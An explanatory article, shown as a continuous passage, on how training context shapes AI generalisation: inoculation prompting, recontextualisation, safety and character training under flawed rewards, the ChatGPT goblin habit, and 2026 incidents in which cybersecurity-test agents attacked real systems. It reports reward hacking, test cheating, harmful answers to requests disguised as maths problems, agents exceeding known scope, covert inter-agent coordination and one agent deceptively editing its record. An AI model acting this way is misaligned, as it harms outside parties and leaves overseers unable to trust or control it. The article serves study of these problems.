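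Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each task separately, so a model would gain nothing by recording the controls for next time. Chen and colleagues instead trained on sequences of four tasks in the same environment. Between tasks, the model wrote notes that it could read in the next one. The notes earned almost no reward directly, but the algorithm gave each step credit for later successes. If $r_\ell$ is the reward for task ℓ in a sequence of S tasks, numbered from 0, the credit for the attempt at task j is

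$$R_j = \frac{1}{S-j}\sum_{\ell=j}^{S-1} r_\ell$$

A model that fails the first task but succeeds at the other three gets a credit of 0.75 for its first attempt. If it fails all four, it gets 0. The credit for notes follows a similar formula. The algorithm compares each credit with the average at the same point in other runs of the same sequence, then makes attempts and notes with above-average credit more probable. Notes that record the controls correctly tend to lead to later successes, so the gradient makes the model more likely to write them.

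Training raised success on both the first and fourth tasks, and the fourth task's advantage grew from about 10 percentage points to 31. The model has no notes during the first task, so the gain there must come from something else. The model may have learned to test the commands more carefully during a game.

In early experiments, Chen and colleagues also tried scoring each sequence by its total reward and giving every step the same credit. This did not train the model effectively in this game, even though the total included the same task rewards. The reward has to depend on good notes, and the algorithm also has to link the reward to those notes.

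The trained model did better on larger maps and in sequences of eight tasks. It also improved at a game it had not trained on, in which the player discovers which pairs of invented elements combine. The results from a third domain, a simulated computer terminal, are harder to interpret. Scores also rose, but they were no higher on later tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little in common. The model did improve from one attempt to the next when it repeated the same terminal task. Chen and colleagues suspect that it had become better at using information within a task, but they do not reach a firm conclusion about the cause.

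They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to infer equations from data, control noisy systems and find low-cost paths across a grid with hidden costs. On the grid, the original model did worse on later tasks than on the first, so its notes and the costs it had uncovered seem to have hurt it. Training reversed this decline. The trained model clearly outperformed the newer Qwen3.8-27B in all three domains and nearly matched the stronger Qwen3.8-Max. However, it had trained on these kinds of environments, and they switched off or limited the models' extended reasoning for the comparison.

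These results are good evidence that a model can learn to use context when doing so earns more reward. They are weaker evidence about what causes the transfer, because Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on the same games one task at a time.

### The same answers with a different prompt

Inoculation prompting allows a more direct test because the training answers stay the same. Two groups developed the method at about the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) added a system prompt that requested an unwanted trait. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) usually put the request in the user's message. Both groups removed the request at test time.

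Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model also used Spanish and capitals for unrelated requests. The researchers then repeated the training with the same answers but put "You always speak in Spanish" before every problem. Tested without that line, the new model almost always answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the training line was about capitals instead, the model tested without it answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

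In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. With no added prompt, the fine-tuned model answered unrelated requests in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the line about Spanish to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Adding a line about French to the French half made it answer in Spanish.

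The earlier model of a general tendency b and an extra tendency w in the presence of a cue suggests how this works. Here the cue is the added prompt. Suppose the trait initially has a probability of 1% without the prompt and q with it, and training continues until the trait has a probability of 99% in the training context. Every step raises b and w equally, so b ends at

$$b_{\text{end}} = b_{\text{start}} + \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

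The more probable the prompt already makes the trait, the less training has to raise b.

| Prompt added during training | Trait with the prompt, before training | Trait without the prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 99% |
| One that doesn't affect the trait | 1% | 50% |
| One that often elicits the trait | 50% | 9% |
| One that usually elicits the trait | 90% | 3% |

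This invented model overstates the effect of irrelevant prompts. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors greatly reduced misalignment, but a placebo prompt with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. Real training may change a model's general tendencies faster than it makes the model's behaviour depend on an irrelevant sentence.

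Tan and colleagues also tested whether a prompt's effect depends on what the model has already learned. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob" now worked about as well as an explicit line about Spanish, although it had not worked before the first stage. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an explicit line about capitals, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Because they created the associations themselves, this is good evidence that earlier training affects how a prompt changes later learning.

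To counter emergent misalignment, they trained models with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced the broad misalignment that followed training on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tests, and on answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still wrote insecure code, cheated or expressed those tastes when the line was absent, perhaps because it described general malice and not the narrow habits. Dubiński and colleagues found that other system prompts can bring the broad misalignment back.

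### Instructions that account for a flaw in the data

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that each taught something useful along with something unwanted.

| Training data | Instruction added during training | Behaviour without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Python programs that pass only the test shown in the prompt | Write code that works only on that test | More correct programs and less cheating |
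| Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambience always meant a high rating | Rate reviews that mention ambience higher | Much better accuracy when the correlation was reversed |
| Answers that praise users, whose solutions are always right | Behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually with slightly lower accuracy on the trained task |
| Persuasive but abusive replies from an online forum | Write a very mean reply | Less abusive and slightly more persuasive replies |

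The last column compares each result with training on the same data without the instruction. The researchers tried multiple instructions of this kind. All of them helped with the programs and the reviews, but some failed with the other two datasets.

The restaurant reviews are the closest to the earlier two-feature example. Ambience was an incidental cue, and no review in the training set contradicted it. Accuracy on reversed reviews fell after ordinary training, but the best instruction recovered most of the loss. An instruction about another category, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. So developers can sometimes stop a model from relying on a cue without counterexamples, by describing the cue in the prompt, if the model already understands the description.

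In the programming experiments, with two of the four instructions, Qwen2-7B wrote correct programs more often after training than before, even when every program in the training data cheated. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these programs without learning to cheat. Leaving the training prompts unchanged and asking for a general solution only at test time worked less well than any of the four instructions.

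Wichers and colleagues then checked whether an instruction works better if it elicits more of the unwanted behaviour before training, as the invented model predicts. The two were correlated in four of five cases, with coefficients of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. The exception was the programming experiment with Qwen2-7B, where none of the instructions elicited cheating before training but they still reduced it afterwards. The researchers point out that this was a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to do so early in fine-tuning, after which the instruction could start to account for the cheating.

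Inoculation can have drawbacks. Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when someone explicitly asked them to. Preliminary experiments suggested that longer training weakens the protection, and adding the instruction to clean forum data made a model worse at following other instructions. Both groups tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the researchers control the answers.

### Recontextualisation

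In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that requests cheating is likely to produce more of it. Azarbal and co-workers avoided this problem, as Wichers and colleagues mention, by using one prompt to produce an answer and another to learn from it. They call the method *recontextualisation*. If the unwanted behaviour is deception, it works as follows:

1. Give the model a request, either unchanged or with an instruction to be honest, and sample an answer.
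2. Score the answer with the usual reward function, which may sometimes favour deception.
3. Replace the prompt with one that is more tolerant of deception, for example by adding an instruction to lie.
4. Update the model as if it had written the answer in response to the new prompt, then repeat the process.

The simple REINFORCE update uses the same context to sample an answer and to calculate the gradient. Recontextualisation uses two:

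$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{sample}}), \qquad \Delta\theta = \eta\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{train}})$$

Rewarding an honest answer makes a model more likely to be honest even when it is told to lie, whereas rewarding a deceptive answer makes it more likely to deceive mainly when it is asked to deceive. Inoculation has only the latter effect, because it starts from answers that already contain the unwanted behaviour.

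In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini tasks that described a flawed method of grading its answers, such as counting keywords. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt, kept the highest-graded one and fine-tuned the model on it. When they used the same prompt for sampling and training, the model exploited the grading more afterwards, whether the prompt encouraged exploitation, discouraged it or did neither. Exploitation fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the sampling prompt.

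Tan and colleagues cite a related experiment, by some of the same researchers, that reversed the contrast and had the opposite effect. Removing explanatory context before training increased cheating, even though the labels identified correct outcomes perfectly. A developer who checks only the answers could therefore approve every training example and still make the model cheat more.

Azarbal and co-workers also trained Llama-3.1-8B with an imperfect lie detector. The reward ranked undetected lies above honest answers and detected lies below them. With a detector that caught 70% of lies, recontextualisation produced less deception than standard training, but the researchers later found that random replacement prompts did about as well. Swapping the prompts had caused the algorithm to discard many updates, which limited how far the model could change. This experiment therefore doesn't support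 the claim that recontextualisation works because of the prompt's meaning, although the keyword-counting experiment does, since irrelevant prompts did not help there.

When the detector caught 95% of lies, the reward was nearly right and recontextualisation did slightly worse than standard training. Deception fell from 11.2% to 6.0% with recontextualisation and to 4.4% with standard training. Recontextualisation also weakened instruction-following somewhat in several experiments, possibly because every training prompt told the model to lie but only about a quarter of its answers were deceptive at first. Training on honest answers to those prompts could teach the model to ignore instructions.

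### Safety training as protection

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after safety training, and they may hope that the safety training protects the model from a flawed reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A language model played the user and rewarded answers by how satisfied that user would be. Half the users wanted sound advice, and the other half were "gameable", meaning they preferred answers with harmful long-term consequences, such as encouragement to start smoking.

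Even with gameable users, a chatbot could earn reward without giving harmful answers, by pleasing them with its tone or by asking questions. The researchers measured how much more harmful its answers to gameable users were than its answers to other users, and took the largest gap during training.

| Environment | Sign that a user is gameable | Correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|---|
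| Therapy chatbot | The prompt describes the user as insecure and easily persuaded | −0.84 |
| General advice chatbot | The user's message seeks approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | The user's message sounds ideologically fixed | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy environment but more harmful in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice environment step by step. Describing the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between size and harm. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users moved the correlation only slightly closer to the therapy result. It came close to that result only when the researchers also removed the difference in writing style, so that the messages no longer showed which users wanted approval.

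Their explanation is that larger models respond better to explicit signs of risk but are also better at exploiting subtle ones. The experiment supports this fairly well, although the first change also altered the simulated user's instructions, which may have changed the reward.

Eshuijs and colleagues trained two base models of about 7 billion parameters in the therapy environment to separate the effect of model size from that of safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models the same size as the base models did little or no harm. The researchers conclude that safety training protected these larger chat models, and argue that it makes harmful answers too rare for reinforcement learning to strengthen. But chat models also differ from base models in other ways, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of safety training.

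The protection was also hard to detect in advance. Three Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap, but the 4-billion-parameter model eventually became more harmful than the two smallest models in its family. Most safety benchmarks did not predict the outcome either. A sycophancy test strongly predicted it in the advice environment but not in therapy. These results come from simulated users and short training runs of 600 examples each, so the directions of the effects are more informative than their sizes.

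### When the reward opposes the character

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tried a more demanding kind of earlier training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a *constitution*, a document that describes how the model should behave. It contained rules against causing harm, lying and gaming evaluations, as well as instructions to prefer certain cheeses and to favour America. These instructed preferences made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

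In character training, the model trained first on invented documents about the constitution, then on answers that complied with it, and finally through reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded compliance. Afterwards it almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did. It also gave fewer harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems.

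The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain language. In the original gpt-oss-20b, the share of harmful answers to new mathematical versions rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. It rose somewhat for requests disguised as code, a similar format, but barely for plain requests or fictional scenes. The increase was therefore mostly limited to the rewarded format.

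Character training delayed this change but did not prevent it. The character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the mathematical requests after 60 steps, and about as often as the original model after 120. When the judge continued to reward compliance with the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. The delay was about as long for a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so it did not come specifically from such a rule.

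However, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed written arguments that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% of the original model's. One such argument described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Khursheed and colleagues suggest that developers could look for these arguments as a warning sign during training. Reminding the models of the constitution after training did not restore their refusals.

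In a second experiment, models trained on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one new set of tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. The researchers then used about a quarter of each training step for questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric. The models cheated just as much on the programming tasks, so rewarding the rule in conversation had not made them follow it when writing code.

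More of the earlier training survived in contexts where the new reward did not oppose it. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with exploitable grading. After training on the harmful mathematical requests, the original model lied more on a separate honesty test, while the character-trained models barely changed. This may help explain why character training persisted through later reinforcement learning in some earlier studies, where the later rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour.

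Khursheed and colleagues studied only one original model and used deliberately artificial rewards. The mathematical disguise appeared in half of each training batch, which gave the model far more practice at breaking its rules than an accidental flaw might. The results show that character training can fail to prevent rule-breaking, but not how quickly it would fail with an ordinary imperfect reward.

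### How much developers need to know in advance

The experiments with Spanish and capital letters are the clearest evidence that training context causes differences in generalisation. Changing only the training prompts, while keeping the answers identical, changed how the model behaved on new requests. The placebo prompts make it unlikely that an arbitrary difference between training and test prompts would have had the same effect.

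To use inoculation, developers have to identify the unwanted behaviour before training and describe it in words, as Wichers and colleagues acknowledge. Small differences in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" greatly reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Tan and colleagues found that prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil. They also found, unexpectedly, that a harmless instruction to write secure code could still bring out misaligned answers after inoculation.

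The description does not always have to be exact. Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt contained a secret trigger and secure code otherwise. They then repeated the training with a system prompt on every example saying that the model was malicious only when an unusual token was present. The trigger lost most of its effect, even though the prompt did not name it and the researchers did not have to mark which examples were harmful. Prompts that left out the idea of a trigger worked much less well. Azarbal and colleagues found that a general instruction to overfit to the grading criteria worked better than a description of the specific trick.

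So developers can sometimes protect a model against a whole class of cues without listing them, but they still have to suspect that the class exists. If they suspect a particular cue, they can change its role in the training data and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A cue nobody has thought of may be missing from both the training changes and the tests.

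## What deployed systems have shown

Deployment may reveal a cue that nobody suspected, because users make requests that no test included. A deployed model has also been through a developer's whole training pipeline rather than one experimental fine-tune. Observing deployed systems can therefore show that spillover happens in practice, and sometimes how common it is.

Evidence from deployed systems is a much weaker guide to causes. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a control model trained on secure code helped to show which part of the data mattered, but a commercial model rarely has a comparable control. Users also choose which features to switch on, and outsiders can't inspect most of the training data.

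### Goblins in ChatGPT

The goblin habit first attracted attention in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

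The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked them to the Nerdy persona, whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. The persona accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

These percentages imply that the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without the persona, and that a third of all mentions came from responses without it. Users could account for some of the difference, since people who choose a nerdy persona may ask more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore also looked at the training process.

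OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that models had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy persona tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

The audit compared answers to the same problem, so differences between tasks cannot explain this result. The result is good evidence that the reward was higher for answers containing these words, but not that the words themselves raised it. The reward was for playfulness, and an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout. Replacing only the creature and scoring the answer again would show whether the word itself affects the score, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

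The model's habit of mentioning goblins could grow whether or not the reward favoured goblins directly. REINFORCE applies the reward to the whole answer, so even words that contributed nothing to a high score become more probable. If the model's playful answers already tended to mention goblins, rewarding playfulness would have been enough to make those mentions more frequent.

### How the habit spread

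OpenAI next tracked the two words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found the nearly equal relative growth described at the start. The absolute rates could still have differed greatly. If the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 4% with the persona and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it, both rates would have quadrupled, but answers with the persona would still mention goblins 100 times as often.

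If training had raised the general tendency b and the extra tendency w equally, as in the earlier model, a fourfold increase in a rare behaviour with the cue would have come with only a twofold increase without it. Instead, the behaviour grew nearly equally in both cases, which suggests that almost all of the change was in the general tendency. The persona prompt determined when the reward applied, but it seems to have done very little to confine the learned behaviour to that persona.

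This is stronger evidence of spillover than the figures from ChatGPT traffic, because users' choices do not affect it. But the model was also learning from other rewards and data, and OpenAI does not describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward. The company presents transfer from the persona as its inference from the evidence as a whole.

It also suggests that a feedback loop strengthened the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If rewarded answers mention goblins more often, some of those answers will enter the fine-tuning data and make the model even more likely to mention goblins. When such an answer is paired with an ordinary prompt, nothing in the data links it to the persona any more.

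A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy persona, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on users selecting that persona.

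How GPT-5.5 acquired the habit is less certain. The examples show that a feedback loop was possible, but not how much it contributed. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have influenced it directly.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy persona in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. If Nerdy responses had mentioned goblins at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have dropped by about two-thirds. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

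That instruction changes the model's context but leaves the learned tendency in its weights. The changes to training address the tendency itself, but the company made them together, so the absence of goblins in a later model would not show which change had worked.

The explanation also comes from the developer. Users can count the goblins in the answers they receive, but they can't examine the reward or the answers it scored during training. The audit, the comparison with and without the prompt, and the rise in GPT-5.5 still make a fairly strong case for spillover, but how much the feedback loop contributed is unknown.

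### Why a fall in accuracy is ambiguous

The word "goblin" is easy to search for, but in many deployments the only sign of trouble is that a model scores worse in one place than in another, for example when a hospital adopts a prediction model that another hospital developed. The cause may be an incidental cue that the model learned at the original hospital, but the fall in accuracy does not establish this.

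A hypothetical model estimates the probability that each patient has a certain illness, using only medically relevant information. Its probabilities are exactly right, and it predicts illness when the probability is above 50%.

| True probability of illness | Share of patients at hospital A | Share of patients at hospital B | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 10% | 95% |
| 40% | 10% | 80% | 60% |
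| 95% | 45% | 10% | 95% |

The model's accuracy is 91.5% at hospital A and 67% at hospital B because hospital B has more borderline patients. The model has learned no incidental cue, and no other model could do better with the same information.

Poor records can have a similar effect. If a hospital records the wrong diagnosis for 10% of its patients, a perfect model will appear to be right only 90% of the time. A policy that ignores context follows no cue, but its score can still fall when the mixture of cases changes, as the constant policy's did in the bandit.

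Stable accuracy can be just as misleading. Suppose a model relies on which ward ordered a test. If two hospitals send their sickest patients to the same kind of ward, the model will do equally well at both, and its dependence on the ward may go unnoticed until one of them reorganises its wards.

A useful first check is to train a second model on hospital B's data, with the same inputs. If this local model also reaches only 67%, the original is probably using most of the information available there. If it reaches 85%, the original has failed to use some of that information, but the reason could be different equipment or a different relationship between symptoms and illness.

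To test whether a model relies on a cue, developers need to change that cue and keep the rest of the record the same. If the prediction changes, the model relies on the cue. Developers can then estimate how much of the fall in accuracy comes from cases where the cue points to the wrong answer.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests differed from ordinary public use, and the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. But the agents met situations the designers had not planned for, and investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

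Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents in six of 141,006 test runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how agents gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the same incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

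In all these tests, the agents' task was to break into a target, so whether an action was acceptable depended on whether the system was part of the exercise.

| Test | Setting the designers assumed | Actual setting | What the agents' reasoning took it to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | A simulation without internet access | Live internet access | Eventually a real company's system, which two of the four runs treated as part of the exercise |
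| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | A simulation without internet access | Live internet access | Possibly the real internet at first, then a simulation |
| Anthropic, internal research model | A simulation without internet access | Live internet access | A simulation, until it recognised a real target |
| OpenAI, mainly an internal research model | Separate agents without internet access | Agents could communicate and reach the internet | A real outside system that was not part of the task |
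| AISI, mainly Mythos 5 | A simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools | Internet access that also let agents act on real people and organisations | Unclear, with mixed evidence |

The agents may have acted this way because they mistook real systems for simulated ones, disregarded limits they knew about, or carried over habits from training. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same agent.

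### Mistaken beliefs about the setting

Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. If a model is acting on a mistaken belief about its setting, it should stop when it learns the truth.

The internal research model treated real systems as simulated for most of its run, but stopped when it worked out that the system it had entered had no connection with the exercise. Its behaviour depended on the relevant feature of the context, although Anthropic would have wanted it to stop sooner.

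Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack if it was on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as further proof. Both the organisations and the date were real.

A model might well treat a date later than most of its training text as evidence of a test, even though such dates are ordinary in deployment. Mythos 5 did not reconsider its belief that it was being tested, and its actions affected 15 real systems. That mistaken belief explains part of its behaviour, but the model reached it by dismissing good evidence, and the belief allowed it to continue with its task. Anthropic thinks the behaviour fell short of ideal whatever the model believed.

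Opus 4.7 fits this explanation least well. In its test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It already knew the company was real, so its mistake was about whether it had permission.

The prompt set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the incidents. It also warns against reading much into the differences between its models, because each faced a different scenario. The latest model may have stopped because it had clearer evidence.

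### Limits the agents knew about

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clearer instructions. According to METR, they were told that only one specified way of reaching the target was allowed and that any other approach would fail. They were also supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack.

Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. METR examined 10 to 30 transcripts for any agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the test, and found none. One agent acknowledged that it was exceeding the scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few others refused to take part or avoided particular actions they considered unethical.

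A belief that everything was simulated therefore cannot explain most of this behaviour. The agents recognised the relevant limit but usually did not act on it.

Many participants already had the answer that would have earned full marks, but after reading a paper about the test, they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so their continued efforts could not improve their scores. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 participants and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The researchers had no time to inspect these classifications carefully, but the written reasoning they quote supports the overall finding.

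So the agents were sensitive to context, but they responded much more to what they believed about the scorer than to the stated limits of the task.

Task difficulty also mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. This is strong evidence that agents without a solution were more likely to join in, although the unsolved tasks may have differed in other ways.

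In some runs at the UK institute (AISI), a badly configured prompt led agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the task within its intended scope. But AISI reports that in other runs agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people.

Willison, a software developer, wrote on his weblog about the incident and was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no cybersecurity filters attacked real targets. The institute found no unsanctioned actions in 112 of the 122 runs, so these conditions made the behaviour possible but were not sufficient to cause it.

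The model also seems to have mattered. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. That leaves nine of the ten runs with these actions for Mythos 5, out of 43 that used it. However, the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and materials online that later agents found and used.

AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions had real effects. When a person challenged one agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The edit shows that the agent was trying to deceive someone, but it might have done the same to a person it believed was simulated.

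### Habits from training

The best evidence about training comes from OpenAI's review of a training run that had contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. During that run, agents increasingly probed the infrastructure around their tasks for ways to cheat, and training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from other training, in which agents had permission to work together. That would be a clear case of spillover. The company measured the rise in this communication but only inferred its origin. METR mentions a similar suggestion from a researcher but could not investigate it, because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the agreed scope.

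These habits varied by context. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of task. The tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and *harness* (the software that connects a model to its tools), neither of which the internal tests had used.

This result is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also means the model's low rate of bad behaviour depended heavily on features of the production setting. As with the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found, a low rate in one setting can hide a much higher rate in another. The comparison does not identify which features were responsible, because the prompt and the harness changed together.

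The evidence therefore suggests that training strengthened certain ways of pursuing a score, and that some settings restrained them much better than others. It fits poorly with the idea that agents carried over test habits regardless of context. Agents could still have ignored limits they knew about. If cheating earned reward in training even when an agent had noted that it might not be allowed, the gradient would have favoured continuing despite such doubts. OpenAI describes a case from its training data in which an agent questioned whether copying a program was allowed, copied it anyway and received a high reward.

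### What investigators would need

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same model the same task many times while independently varying how obvious it is that the target is real and how clearly the instructions exclude it. If mistaken beliefs are the main cause, attacks should become rare once it is clear that the target is real and off limits. If the model knows the limits but gives them little weight, it will often state them correctly and continue the attack. To trace the behaviour to training, researchers would also need copies of the model from before and after the suspected stage.

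Outside investigators have not had this kind of access. In the Hugging Face case, METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, but it could not run the model mainly responsible. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although that model had also taken part in the attack. The team caught several errors in the analysis and expected that it had missed others.

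METR had already recorded 44 cases of agents from large AI companies defying users, escaping test setups or fabricating results when it called for independent investigations of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This number does not show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many comparable runs had no incident. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 do not give a general rate either, because the result depends on how many of those runs offered a way to reach real systems. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so they can test a developer's explanation directly.
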